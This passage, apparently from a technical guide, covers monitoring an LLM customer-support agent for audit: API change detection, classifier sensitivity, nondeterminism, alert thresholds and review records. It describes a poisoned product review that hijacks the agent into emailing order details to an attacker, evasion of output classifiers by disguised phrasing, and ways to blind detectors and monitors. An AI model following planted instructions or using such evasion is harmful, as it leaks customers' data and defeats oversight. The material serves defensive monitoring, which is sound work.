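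Later methods are cheaper and can detect smaller changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the letter "x" and requests one token in reply. The test records the probabilities that the API reports for the most likely tokens and compares their averages over time. On 290 slightly altered models, it had an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for the test from *Model Equality Testing*. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for the older test.

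They also monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. Likely changes ranged from about 2.2 a year per endpoint at Fireworks to 0.8 at Chutes. A company that rents one model for a year can expect one or two changes that it may not hear about. The method works only if the API reports probabilities. On OpenRouter, a large gateway, 23% of the reachable endpoints did.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* removes that requirement by using *border inputs*, prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely first token of the response. At the lowest randomness setting, a model usually gives the same first token every time. On a border input it can give either one, and a tiny change in its weights can break the tie. To find border inputs, the customer sends random prompts three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. This took fewer than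 1,500 requests for most of the production APIs in the study. The method performed as well as those that need probabilities, and cost a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that use only the text.

Another approach, by Zhu and colleagues, needs a local copy of the original model. According to *DiFR* (2025), this method draws one answer from the API and about 100 from the copy, then checks whether the API's answer ranks where it should among them. A company that rents a closed model has no such copy and can compare the API's answers only with earlier answers from the same API. It can therefore detect a change, but it can't tell whether the provider was serving the advertised model to begin with.

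None of these tests shows whether a change matters to customers. A software update at the provider could alter the response to "x" without affecting the support agent's refunds. Other changes affect only certain requests. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's June announcement of hidden safeguards against using Claude to develop competing models. The safeguards would make the model less effective, without notice to the user, in about 0.03% of traffic. A one-letter prompt would presumably never trigger them.

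The company should therefore run one of these cheap tests every hour and its own fixed test prompts every night. If the hourly test detects a change, the company can run the test prompts immediately to check whether the change affects the flag rate.

### When the flag rate falls

A flag rate can fall because shoppers have become more polite or because the classifier has become more accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced separate classifiers for prompts and outputs with one that reads each output alongside its conversation, refusals on production traffic fell from 0.073% to 0.038%. Testers also found about half as many serious weaknesses per thousand attempts, although that figure is based on only two weaknesses.

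But the rate also falls when the classifier stops catching violations, and for the support agent that fall is small because three quarters of the flags are false alarms, which continue regardless of sensitivity. If the sensitivity drops from 90% to 50%, the daily total drops from 200 to about 178, well inside the control limits. A classifier that missed every disallowed output would still flag about 150 harmless ones a day, just below the lower limit of 158. A CUSUM chart would detect the drop to 178 in about five days if the flags were independent. For the shop with 2,000 outputs a day, losing all sensitivity would reduce the daily flags from eight to six, and no chart would detect that quickly.

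An attacker can cause such a loss on purpose. Cunningham and colleagues describe testers who got a model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings" or to write its answer as a riddle. A classifier that reads only the output is unlikely to flag such answers. If existing abusive users adopted these methods, the flag rate would fall just as their attacks began to succeed.

Staff can also lower the flag rate over several years by adding exceptions for false alarms. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) studied this in public collections of intrusion-detection rules. One rule ignores everything in the "Program Files" folder, and a comment beside it tells users to replace the folder with the specific programs they need to exempt. The exception stayed unchanged for three and a half years, and everyone who downloaded the rule inherited it. The company should give every exception an expiry date, even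 if the exception is reasonable when added.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a language model checking the work of a transaction-handling agent reported no defects in one batch, while human reviewers confirmed 23. The Rogan–Gladen formula couldn't correct the reported rate because its numerator can't be positive when the observed rate is zero, however low the sensitivity.

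The company should therefore test the classifier's sensitivity directly. It can run the classifier every day on the same 100 outputs that reviewers have confirmed as disallowed. If the classifier normally catches 90 and today catches 70, something is wrong, whatever the flag rate. The test results are also good evidence for the AICPA's point of focus on checking that detection tools work. The set needs new examples periodically, because a classifier can keep catching old kinds of violations while missing new ones.

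Reading a random sample of unflagged outputs uncovers few missed violations. At 90% sensitivity, the classifier misses about six violations a day among almost 50,000 outputs, so a daily sample of 500 would include one about every 18 days. Reviewers will find more if they read the outputs that scored just below the classifier's cut-off.

A second detector can also find violations that the first one misses. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026), Claude assesses each conversation for potential harm immediately after it responds. On Fable 5, the self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Since June 2026, it has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. It also records separately whether the model refused, so a company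 using a similar method could check whether a fall in flags came with a rise in refusals.

A 1% false-positive rate would mean up to 500 false flags a day for the support agent, so reviewers would have to start with the high-priority cases. Planted instructions could also mislead the assessment. If the two detectors normally agree but only the first one's flag rate falls while the second's stays level, the company should suspect a problem with the first detector before concluding that shoppers are behaving better.

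## Setting thresholds when outputs vary and attacks are rare

Each detector described so far produces a score, and the company must decide how high a score warrants investigation. This is harder than for a conventional detector because the same request can get a different score each time. Also, nearly all sessions are harmless, so even a small error rate produces far more false alerts than real ones.

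### Why one prompt gives different outputs

Most of the variation is deliberate. For each token, the model scores every candidate, and the service divides the scores by a setting called the *temperature* before converting them into probabilities. If only two tokens are plausible and their scores differ by 1, the leading token has a 73% chance of being chosen at a temperature of 1 and an 88% chance at 0.5. At a temperature of 0, the service always takes the leading token, so the same prompt should give the same output.

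Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a September 2025 experiment in which researchers sent an open-weight model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

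The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ is computed as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) is computed as 0.1. A server usually processes several users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. A shopper's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

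When the researchers fixed the order of the additions, all 1,000 answers were identical, but a speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown of about 34%. A company that rents its model usually can't do this.

Batching changes few tokens. *MarginGate* (2026) measured changes in 0.3% to 1.3% of tokens across five open models. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), batching changed 62 of 32,640 tokens, and in every case the two most likely tokens were almost tied. The effect on safety decisions is also small. Kadadekar's *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) first found that batching changed 0.51% of safety labels, but a manual review confirmed only 17 of 63 candidate changes, which lowered the estimate to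 about 0.16%.

Random sampling matters much more. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four small models, five times at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full help. On average, 7.8% of prompts got more than one label across the five runs at temperature 0, and 19.4% did at temperature 1. These figures are not directly comparable with Kadadekar's, because the judge's inconsistency caused some of the changes and Larsen counted a prompt if any of its five runs differed.

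The safety classifier's score can vary too. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) kept the text and the classifier fixed and changed only the shape of the batch. At full precision, no labels changed. In a common lower-precision format, the predicted probabilities moved by up to 57 percentage points, and labels changed mostly when the scores were close. Before re-scoring stored outputs to check whether its classifier has changed, the company should run the same classifier on them twice to learn how many labels change anyway.

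Because outputs vary, a harmless rerun doesn't prove that an alert was false, so reviewers have to judge the recorded trace. If the poisoned review hijacks the support agent in one session out of ten, a single rerun will be harmless 90% of the time, and 20 reruns will all be harmless 12% of the time.

### Estimating a prompt's flag probability

Because outputs vary, each prompt has a *flag probability*, the chance that the safety classifier will flag an output generated from it. The company estimates this by sending the prompt several times under the live service's settings and dividing the number of flagged outputs by the total. Three flags in 20 outputs give an estimate of 15%. No flags in 20 outputs is weak evidence that a prompt is safe, because a prompt with a flag probability of 14% would produce no flags about 5% of the time.

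Running each test prompt several times can make the average flag rate look more precise than it is. Suppose the company sends 100 prompts ten times each, and the classifier flags 200 of the 1,000 outputs. If the outputs were independent, the standard error of the 20% flag rate would be √(0.2 × 0.8 / 1,000), or 1.3 percentage points. But the classifier may have flagged every output from 20 of the prompts and none from the other 80. In that case the repeats added no information, and the company has only 100 independent results.

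The correct method is to calculate each prompt's own flag rate first and then use the spread of those rates:

standard error = standard deviation of the prompts' flag rates / √(number of prompts)

In this example it gives 4.0 percentage points, three times the naive figure. If all 100 prompts had a flag probability of 20%, it would give about 1.3 points, so it works in both cases. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this method and warns against pooling all the answers. Groups of related prompts also make the naive standard error too small. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. *evalci* (2026) describes software that makes these corrections.

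Each extra repeat of a prompt improves the estimate of the average by less than the one before. In an example from Miller, the prompts' probabilities of a correct answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Collecting four answers per prompt instead of one halves the variance of the average, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds. If the company can generate only a fixed number of outputs, it will estimate the average better by adding prompts than by repeating them. Repeats are worthwhile when it needs to know about individual prompts.

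This standard error measures how well the result would carry over to other prompts of the same kind. To test whether the agent has changed overnight on the same 100 prompts, the company should subtract each prompt's old rate from its new one and calculate the standard error of these differences. The subtraction removes the permanent differences between prompts.

The company shouldn't lower the temperature to make the tests steadier, because the results would no longer describe the agent that shoppers use, and the average might not become more precise. In another of Miller's examples, the variance at temperature 0 is three times the variance that remains after unlimited repeats at the normal temperature.

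### Why most alerts are false

Suppose ten of a million sessions are attacks, and a detector catches 99% of attacks but also flags 1% of harmless sessions. It will catch about ten attacks and raise about 10,000 false alerts. The precision, the share of alerts that are real, is

precision = *b* × *d* / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

where *b* is the share of sessions that are attacks (the *base rate*), *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-positive rate. For this detector it is about 0.1%.

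| False-positive rate | False alerts in a million sessions | Attacks caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9.9 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9.9 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9.9 | 50% |

The support agent handles a million sessions in 100 days. At a base rate of roughly 1 in 100,000, about ten of those sessions would be attacks, or one every ten days. For half the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate must also be about 1 in 100,000. Better detection hardly helps, because even a perfect detector would catch only ten attacks.

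*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument for a small computer network that produced a million log records a day. Two break-ins a day affected ten records each, so the base rate was 2 in 100,000. With perfect detection, two thirds of the alerts would be real at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, but only about 2% would be real at a rate of 1 in 1,000.

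Axelsson expected staff to start ignoring the detector well before that point. Nobody had tested this in computer security, so the evidence came from studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. These studies suggested that most people would stop trusting an alarm that was wrong half the time.

Published precision figures can overstate the share of alerts that will be real in production if the test set contains too many attacks. In *StepShield* (2026), a language model that monitors agents catches 95.4% of bad runs and flags 5.6% of good ones. About 60% of its alerts are real on a test set where 8.1% of runs are bad, which the paper treats as a realistic rate. With one attack in 100,000 sessions, the same monitor would raise about 5,900 false alerts for each real one.

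The number of alerts also depends on what the company counts as one observation. If a detector tests each of five tool calls separately, a harmless session has five chances to cause a false alert. Grouping related alerts leaves fewer to read. For example, the poisoned review hijacks several sessions a day, and an analyst who recognises one of them can search for every other session that retrieved the same review. The company should therefore group alerts by account and by retrieved passage before anyone reads them.

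### Four ways to choose a threshold

The company can set the threshold at a quantile of clean data. It scores a set of sessions that it believes to be harmless and chooses the threshold so that only a set share of them, *α*, scores higher. With 100,000 clean sessions and *α* = 0.1%, the threshold lies just below the 100th highest score. This method is simple and doesn't require knowing what attacks look like, but it assumes that the sessions are clean and that future traffic will resemble them.

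Setting the threshold from clean sessions also takes a lot of data when the target false-positive rate is very low. With a target of 1 in 100,000 and only 100,000 clean sessions, the company would have to base the threshold on the single strangest session. The relative error of the resulting rate is roughly 1/√(*n* × *α*), where *n* is the number of clean sessions and *α* is the target rate. For a 10% error at this target, the company would need ten million clean sessions.

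*Conformal p-values* add a guarantee that holds for a calibration set of any size. The company compares a new score *s* with the scores of *n* clean sessions:

*p* = (1 + number of clean scores at or above *s*) / (*n* + 1)

If four of 999 clean calibration sessions score at least as high as the new one, *p* is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. The detector raises an alert when *p* is at most *α*. A harmless session then triggers an alert with probability at most *α*, provided that new harmless sessions and the calibration sessions are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. A new shop or a change of model breaks this assumption. The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can give a higher false-alarm rate. With *n* calibration sessions, *p* can't be smaller than 1/(*n* + 1), so a threshold of 1 in 100,000 requires at least 99,999 clean sessions.

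*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) compared conformal thresholds with ordinary validation-set thresholds on a collection of nearly 40,000 emails, at a target false-positive rate of 1%. When Claude Sonnet 4 scored the emails, the conformal threshold lowered the false-positive rate from 4.0% to 0.8% and detection from 93.8% to 87.5%. GPT-4o gave only ten distinct scores, so a company using it would have few possible thresholds. With GPT-4o, the conformal threshold lowered detection from 88.7% to 56.4%.

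The conformal method's advantage is that it finds a suitable threshold before deployment. It doesn't make a detector better at ranking emails, and the researchers acknowledge that an ordinary threshold set to the right value would perform identically. They recommend at least 1,000 clean examples for calibration. With only 100, the false-positive rate varied a lot between calibration sets.

*Conf-Guard* (2026) uses a similar method to limit missed attacks instead of false alerts. It calibrates on conversations that contain jailbreaks and guarantees a limit on the share of attacks that succeed. This guarantee requires new attacks to resemble the ones used for calibration, and attackers have an incentive to make them different. A detector could also satisfy the guarantee by stopping every conversation at the start, so the company would have to measure false alerts separately.

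*The cost of a miss against a false alarm.* Reading a session is worthwhile when

odds of an attack > cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed attack

Suppose a review costs $5 and an undetected attack costs $5,000. The company should then investigate any session with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an attack. If only 1 in 100,000 sessions is an attack, a session's score has to be at least 100 times as common among attacks as among harmless sessions to justify a review.

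Of the four methods, only this one accounts for harm directly, and it shows that low precision may be acceptable. But it needs a base rate and a cost, which the company usually has to guess. If attacks are ten times as common as the company assumes, the required ratio falls from 100 to 10.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that when attackers are rare, acting on every alert is expensive, but ignoring alerts makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding how to respond.

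A company can base the threshold on the number of alerts its staff can review. If reviewers have time for 20 sessions a day out of 10,000, the company can set the threshold at the top 0.2%. This assumes that traffic is steady and that the highest scores are the most dangerous. Review capacity is a sensible limit, but it shouldn't be the only basis for the threshold, because it is unrelated to the size of the risk. The company also shouldn't just review the 20 highest-scoring sessions each day, because an attacker could fill those places with strange but harmless sessions, and nobody would notice that the number of high scores had risen.

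### A threshold for the support agent

The earlier definition of an unusual prompt uses a threshold of 99.9%. The company can check whether this is reasonable for the 10,000 first messages a day, leaving aside retrieved passages and later messages.

1. *Clean data.* The company collects 30 days of first messages and removes confirmed attacks and unresolved alerts. About 300,000 remain. The threshold is the 300th largest distance, and its false-positive rate should be accurate to within about 6%. With this much data, the conformal method gives almost the same threshold.
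2. *Staff time.* The threshold produces about ten false alerts a day. At six minutes each, reviewers need an hour. If the alerts are independent, there will be more than 15 on about one day in twenty, so the company needs some spare time or a rule for carrying alerts over.
3. *Detection.* The company plants 200 test attacks in copies of real messages, and the detector catches 80 of them, or 40%.
4. *Cost.* With one attack in 100,000 sessions, ten days bring 100 false alerts and an average of 0.4 detected attacks. The reviews cost $500 and prevent an expected loss of $2,000.

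On these assumptions, 99.9% is a reasonable threshold. Lowering it to 99.8% would cost another $500 every ten days, which would be worthwhile only if detection rose by more than ten percentage points. If a missed attack cost $50,000, the cost rule might justify far more alerts than the staff could read. The company would then have to hire reviewers, improve the detector or block the dangerous actions with ordinary code.

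Only one alert in about 250 would be real. Reviewers who spend weeks on harmless messages may start approving messages without reading them properly. The company can occasionally plant a test attack in the queue to check that reviewers still notice attacks.

### Many tests at once

A low false-positive rate for one detector doesn't guarantee a low rate for the whole system. Suppose the company tracks five measures for each of its forty shops on daily charts with limits at three standard deviations. Each of the 200 charts has a 0.27% chance of a false alert each day, so the company should expect 0.54 false alerts a day, or about one every two days.

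The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the acceptable chance of any false alert by the number of tests. For a 5% chance per day across all 200 charts, each chart gets 0.025%, which moves the limits to about 3.7 standard deviations and makes every chart less sensitive.

The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of alerts that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls it by ranking the day's *m* p-values from smallest to largest. It finds the largest rank *i* at which the p-value is at most *i* × *q* / *m*, where *q* is the chosen false discovery rate, and reports everything up to that rank. Here are the five smallest p-values from 200 charts, with *q* set to 10%:

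| Rank | p-value | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | Report |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0010 | Report |
| 3 | 0.0012 | 0.0015 | Report |
| 4 | 0.0019 | 0.0020 | Report |
| 5 | 0.0040 | 0.0025 | Don't report |

If the higher ranks are also over their limits, the procedure reports four charts. A Bonferroni correction at 10% would report only the first two.

With a daily false discovery rate of 10%, more than 10% of the year's alerts can be false. On a day when nothing is wrong, every alert is false, and the procedure allows up to a 10% chance of raising at least one. If only three days in a year have real problems, the company could have about 36 days with nothing but false alerts. False-discovery control is most useful when several real problems occur at once, for example after a model update that affects many shops.

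Conformal p-values depend on one another because they all rely on the same clean sessions. If those sessions happen to have unusually low scores, all the new p-values will be too small. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains how false-discovery procedures can still work with this dependence. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) reports that the dependence invalidates some other methods, including Fisher's standard way of combining p-values.

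Another remedy is to combine several signals into one score and set a single threshold. Suppose a session has p-values of 0.02 for its prompt, 0.01 for its tool calls and 0.05 for the age of the account. None of these would trigger an alert at a threshold of 0.001, or 0.1%. If the signals were independent, the product of the three, 0.00001, is so small that a harmless session would have one as small only about 0.08% of the time. This is just below the 0.1% threshold, so the combined score would trigger an alert.

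The signals are correlated, since new customers may also write unusual messages. The company should therefore calculate the product for past clean sessions and set the threshold from those values, not from the formula for independent signals. Combining signals works badly when an attack affects only one of them, because the ordinary values of the others hide it. A very strict separate threshold for each signal would cover that case.

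### Tests that allow continual checking

Repeatedly testing the same growing set of data also raises the chance of a false alert. If the company applies a test with a 5% false-positive rate after each of ten equal batches of data, the chance of at least one false alert is about 19%, and it keeps rising with more checks. The average run length of a CUSUM chart already accounts for repeated checks. Another kind of test limits the chance of ever raising a false alert, however often the company checks.

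The test starts with a value of 1 and multiplies it after each output:

new value = old value × (probability of the result under the suspected rate / probability under the normal rate)

Suppose the normal flag rate is 0.4% and the company wants to detect a rise to 0.8%. It keeps a score that starts at 1. Each flagged output doubles the score, and each unflagged output multiplies it by 0.992/0.996, which reduces it by about 0.4%. If the flag rate is still 0.4%, the score's expected value stays at 1. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that such a score has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching 1,000. The company can therefore check the score after every output and raise an alert when it reaches 1,000.

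If the rate doubles at the start of the test, this should take about 4,450 outputs, or just over two hours at 50,000 outputs a day. If the rate doubles later, the value will already have shrunk considerably. After 12 normal hours, the test would need roughly another 12 hours to recover.

To avoid this delay, the company can start a new test every hour and raise each threshold to 24,000. The chance that any of the day's 24 tests will ever cause a false alert is still at most 1 in 1,000. If the rate doubles just as a new test starts, detection should take a little over three hours.

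The guarantee fails if the true normal rate is above 0.4% or if the flags aren't independent. Ten flags in a row from one shopper would multiply the value by about 1,000. Counting each flagged account only once a day, and recalculating the rates to match, would help.

A simpler approach is to use only recent data. The detector in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) applies conformal p-values to a moving window of prompts, so each prompt stops affecting its decisions after a fixed number of steps. This lets it respond to a new kind of traffic, but an attacker who works slowly enough may never leave much evidence in the window at once.

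### Replaying traffic and planting attacks

Before using a threshold, the company should test it on sessions other than those used to choose it. In a replay, the company runs the detector on several weeks of past sessions as if they were live and counts the alerts for each day. Reviewers then have to read these alerts, since some may be real attacks that nobody had noticed.

If 10,000 harmless sessions cause no alerts, the true false-positive rate could still be about 3 in 10,000. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the company would need about 300,000 harmless sessions with no alerts, which is a month of the support agent's traffic.

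To measure detection, the company plants known attacks in copies of past sessions. When testing detectors for agents, Liu labelled outputs reliably by running the same tool calls in a clean environment and in one with planted instructions. An output was labelled as attacked if it differed from its clean version. Searching for the planted text would have missed cases because some tools changed the line breaks.

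The company should count the sessions that contain false alerts as well as the outputs that are falsely flagged. In Liu's tests, the detector ProtectAI v2 flagged 30% of the harmless outputs in one set. Most tasks involved several outputs, so 69% of the tasks had at least one false alert. At that rate, most customer requests would fail if the service blocked every flagged output.

A provider should report the detection rate for each type of attack at the threshold it will use. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that read a model's internal activations or gradients against twelve families of jailbreak. On Llama 3, the MTK detector had an AUROC of 0.918 against the SAA family but caught only 0.2% of those attacks at a 5% false-positive rate. At a 1% false-positive rate, no detector caught more than 42% of attacks on average across the families,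 on any model.

A small change in the threshold can have a large effect on the detection rate. On Llama 2, MTK caught 11% of SAA attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. The company should therefore calculate the detection rate at several nearby thresholds before choosing one. These published attacks were not designed to evade the detector, so a determined attacker would probably evade it more often.

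A final test in the live service can check every step from the log to the reviewer. The company can use a marked test account with simulated tools, post a harmless version of the poisoned review to a test shop, and measure how long somebody takes to respond. It should keep this traffic out of the baseline.

### False-positive rates outside the test data

Recent studies give good reason to distrust a false-positive rate measured on someone else's data. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on Dolly, a collection of tidy instructions. On real chatbot prompts from ToxicChat, MTK's rate rose to between 12% and 27%, depending on the model. On a second set of real prompts, 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded 5%. Setting the threshold on real prompts brought the rate back to about 5% but reduced detection, with MTK's average detection rate on Llama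 2 falling from 97% to 57%. The 97% had depended partly on a threshold that caused more false alarms on real prompts, which the test on Dolly didn't reveal.

Agents' tool outputs can be even harder for detectors. In Liu's tests, ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 67% of harmless outputs from simulated customer service. Across all fifteen detectors, false-positive rates on tool outputs ranged from zero to more than 90%. Zavrak cites an earlier detector, trained on synthetic agent traces, that flagged 66.7% of harmless data. In Liu's tests, a detector's false-positive ranking on one agent benchmark predicted its ranking on the other fairly well, while detection rankings transferred poorly. A false-positive rate from a similar agent may therefore help narrow the choice of detector.

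Difficult test sets such as PIDS-Bench can make a detector look worse than it is. *PGuard* (2026) reports that a family of guardrail models flagged between 6% and 15% of harmless prompts in tests designed to provoke false alarms, but 3.7% to 5.1% of real harmless text prompts. Even these lower rates would produce roughly 400 to 500 false alerts a day for the support agent.

A threshold can also stop working when the prompts stay the same but the model changes. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then replaced the underlying model. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 cases and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC never changed by more than 0.006, so a company that monitored only AUROC would have missed the problem.

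| Detector and study | Data used to set the threshold | Data used to test it | Intended rate | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK (Tehabsim and colleagues) | Tidy instructions | Real chatbot prompts | 5% | 12–27% |
| Probe, worst case (Shire and Kim) | Harmless prompts, old model | Harmless prompts, new model | 1% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, ordinary threshold (Bista and colleagues) | Validation emails | Other emails from the same sources | 1% | 4.0% |
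| BERT, conformal threshold (Bista and colleagues) | Emails from Enron | Emails from SpamAssassin | 1% | 2.1% |

### When to set the threshold again

Shire and Kim corrected the threshold after a model change by running stored harmless prompts through the new model and resetting the threshold from the new scores. In the nine cases from the first phase of the study, this brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target, without any new labels. Bista and colleagues similarly advise companies to score fresh harmless examples and recalibrate after any change of model or prompt, before deployment.

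The stored prompts need protection from tampering, though. When Shire and Kim replaced ten of 1,000 stored prompts with high-scoring harmful ones, those ten filled the top 1% of scores, and the new threshold flagged less than 2% of harmful prompts. The held-out clean period would be a good source for the support agent's stored prompts if few people can edit it.

If a change that restarts a baseline also affects the scores, the company should set a new threshold. It can check whether the scores have changed by re-scoring 10,000 stored harmless sessions. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about ten should score above the threshold, so 30 would clearly indicate a change. The company should also reconsider the threshold when a new shop changes the traffic, when it discovers a missed attack, or when the harm a missed attack could do changes. For each reset, it should record the old and new values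 and the reason.

A sudden increase in alerts isn't a sufficient reason to reset the threshold. If the company raises the threshold whenever reviewers are busy, a large attack will make its own sessions harder to detect. Reviewers should first find out what caused the increase. If the detector hasn't changed, they should investigate the new alerts at the old threshold.

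## From alert to audit evidence

When a detector raises an alert, someone at the company has to find the cause and, under the second half of CC7.2, decide whether the anomaly is a security event. In a Type 2 examination, the auditor may ask about that decision nearly a year later, so the people who handle the alert have to leave records that someone who wasn't involved can check.

### One alert, step by step

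Suppose that on a Tuesday a shopper asks the support agent how tall the lamp is. The search component retrieves the poisoned review, and the agent looks up fifty orders and tries to send an email to an outside address. The company has not yet written the code that would refuse such lookups, and the prompt detector scored the review just below its threshold. But the tool-call detector checks every email before the service sends it. In the baseline, an email to an outside address followed a lookup in 1 in 9,000 sessions about products, which is below the threshold of 1 in 1,000, so at 14:07 the service holds the email and raises an alert.

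*Filtering* comes first. The company's filters discard exact duplicates and alerts from its own test account, and this alert is neither. Filters save reviewers time, but they can hide an attack. If an engineer gets tired of false alarms and sets the filter to ignore every address at a popular email provider, an attacker can avoid review by using an account there. The company should keep the discarded alerts, along with the rule that discarded each one, and have someone read a few every week.

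*Grouping* puts alerts that share an account or a retrieved passage into one case. Two other alerts involve the same review. One is for an email the service held at 13:31 the same day. The other is from Sunday, and a reviewer has already closed it as harmless.

*Review* starts at 15:20, when the engineer responsible for the agent opens the case and reads the traces. The engineer writes: "The shopper asked for the lamp's height. Review 4471 contains an instruction to email recent orders to an outside address. The agent looked up 50 orders and tried to send them. The email was held." Anyone with access to the trace can check each of those sentences. A note such as "reviewed, no issue" would give an auditor nothing to check.

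The *decision* is fairly easy here because the AICPA's definition of a security event includes attempted unauthorized access that could cause harm. The case qualifies even though the service held Tuesday's emails, and the engineer doesn't have to assess the damage first. If a faulty edit to the system prompt had caused the email, the outcome might have been "error, not a security event", and the case would have gone to the product team. An "unclear" outcome needs a second reader and a deadline so that engineers don't use it to close difficult cases.

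The *hand-over* to incident response follows at 15:50. Under CC7.3, the incident team has to find out whether the event has caused or could cause the company to break its commitments. It searches for every session that retrieved the review and finds 23. In 20, the model did not follow the planted instructions. In two, both on Tuesday, the service held the email. In the remaining session, on Sunday, the service also held the email, but the reviewer on duty approved it after 40 seconds, and the details of 50 orders went to the attacker. The company has broken its promise about order details, so this is a security incident, and the company starts its response programme under CC7.4.

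Each step leaves a record:

| Step | Record |
|---|---|
| Detection | Alert number, time, session and held call; the score and the threshold; the versions of the definition, baseline, model and system prompt |
| Filtering | Every discarded alert and the rule that discarded it |
| Grouping | Case number, the three alert numbers and the identifier of the review |
| Review | The reviewer's name, when the reviewer opened each trace, and the finding |
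| Decision | The outcome, the reason for it, who decided and when |
| Hand-over | Incident number, and when the incident team accepted the case |

The company normally deletes the text of a session after 30 days, but an auditor might ask in January about an alert from March. The company should keep the trace behind every alert until the auditor has issued the report. The prompt detector raises about 3,650 alerts a year on 3.65 million first messages, so for that detector the exception covers roughly one session in a thousand. If the company has promised the shops that it deletes all text after a month, it still has to tell them about the exception.

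### What the auditor tests

Auditors can test a control in four basic ways: asking staff about it (inquiry), watching staff carry it out (observation), examining documents and settings (inspection), or repeating it independently (re-performance). The audit firm A-LIGN lists these methods in its SOC 2 report on ContractPod Technologies' AI contract software (ContractPod Technologies, 2024). An engineer's assurance that the team reads every alert is weak evidence by itself.

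The criteria do not prescribe particular tests for a language-model service, but an auditor following ordinary practice would probably start by asking for a complete list of the support agent's alerts for the period. A list from the ticket system omits alerts that never became tickets, which probably nobody read, so the auditor can compare the tickets with the detector's log. If the log contains 3,712 alerts and the ticket system only 3,655, the company has to account for the other 57. If the filters discarded 50 of those for recorded reasons, seven remain that nobody handled.

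The auditor then takes a sample of alerts and follows each one to its outcome. For a control that operates many times a day, firms often test between 25 and 60 items. If reviewers had skipped 5% of alerts, a random sample of 25 would contain none of the skipped ones 28% of the time. With a sample of 60, that chance falls to 5%.

Random sampling has another weakness when attacks are rare. Only about 15 of the prompt detector's 3,650 alerts in a year would be real attacks, so a random sample of 25 has about a 10% chance of including one. The auditor would learn how the company handles strange but harmless messages, and probably nothing about how it handles attacks. It makes sense to test every case that became a security event as well as the random sample. For a few of the alerts that reviewers closed as harmless, the auditor could also read the trace and reach a conclusion before comparing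 it with the reviewer's finding. This would have a fair chance of exposing a habit of 40-second approvals.

Changes to thresholds need a separate test. The auditor should take the list of changes from the version history of the detector's settings, because a list of approvals would omit any change that nobody approved. Each sampled change should have a reason, the results of a replay on past traffic, and an approval from someone other than the person who made the change, dated before the change took effect. The test should also include new baselines, filter rules and exceptions in the safety classifier, because these can silence a detector just as a higher threshold can. An engineer might also edit the live system directly and leave no trace in the version history. To detect this, the company can compute a hash of the live settings every hour and compare it with the hash of the approved version.

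Finally, the auditor needs proof that the detectors were running, because a broken detector and a quiet day both produce no alerts. The company can record how many sessions the agent handled each day and how many the detector scored. If the agent handled 10,000 sessions on 3 May and the detector scored 6,200, the auditor will ask about the other 3,800. Even if the counts match, the detector may have been reading the wrong data, for example because a software upgrade renamed a field. To catch this, the company can plant a test session every day that should always raise an alert, which also gives the auditor 365 dated results a year to inspect.

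Sometimes a control is never needed during the audit period. ContractPod Technologies requires staff to acknowledge changes to the employee handbook, but the handbook did not change during the period, and the auditor recorded this in the test results. An auditor could do the same for the support agent's hand-over procedure in a year without security events. Readers would then know that the procedure exists but that nobody has yet used it on a real case. A practice incident would give the company some evidence, though less than a real one.

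### Exceptions and missed attacks

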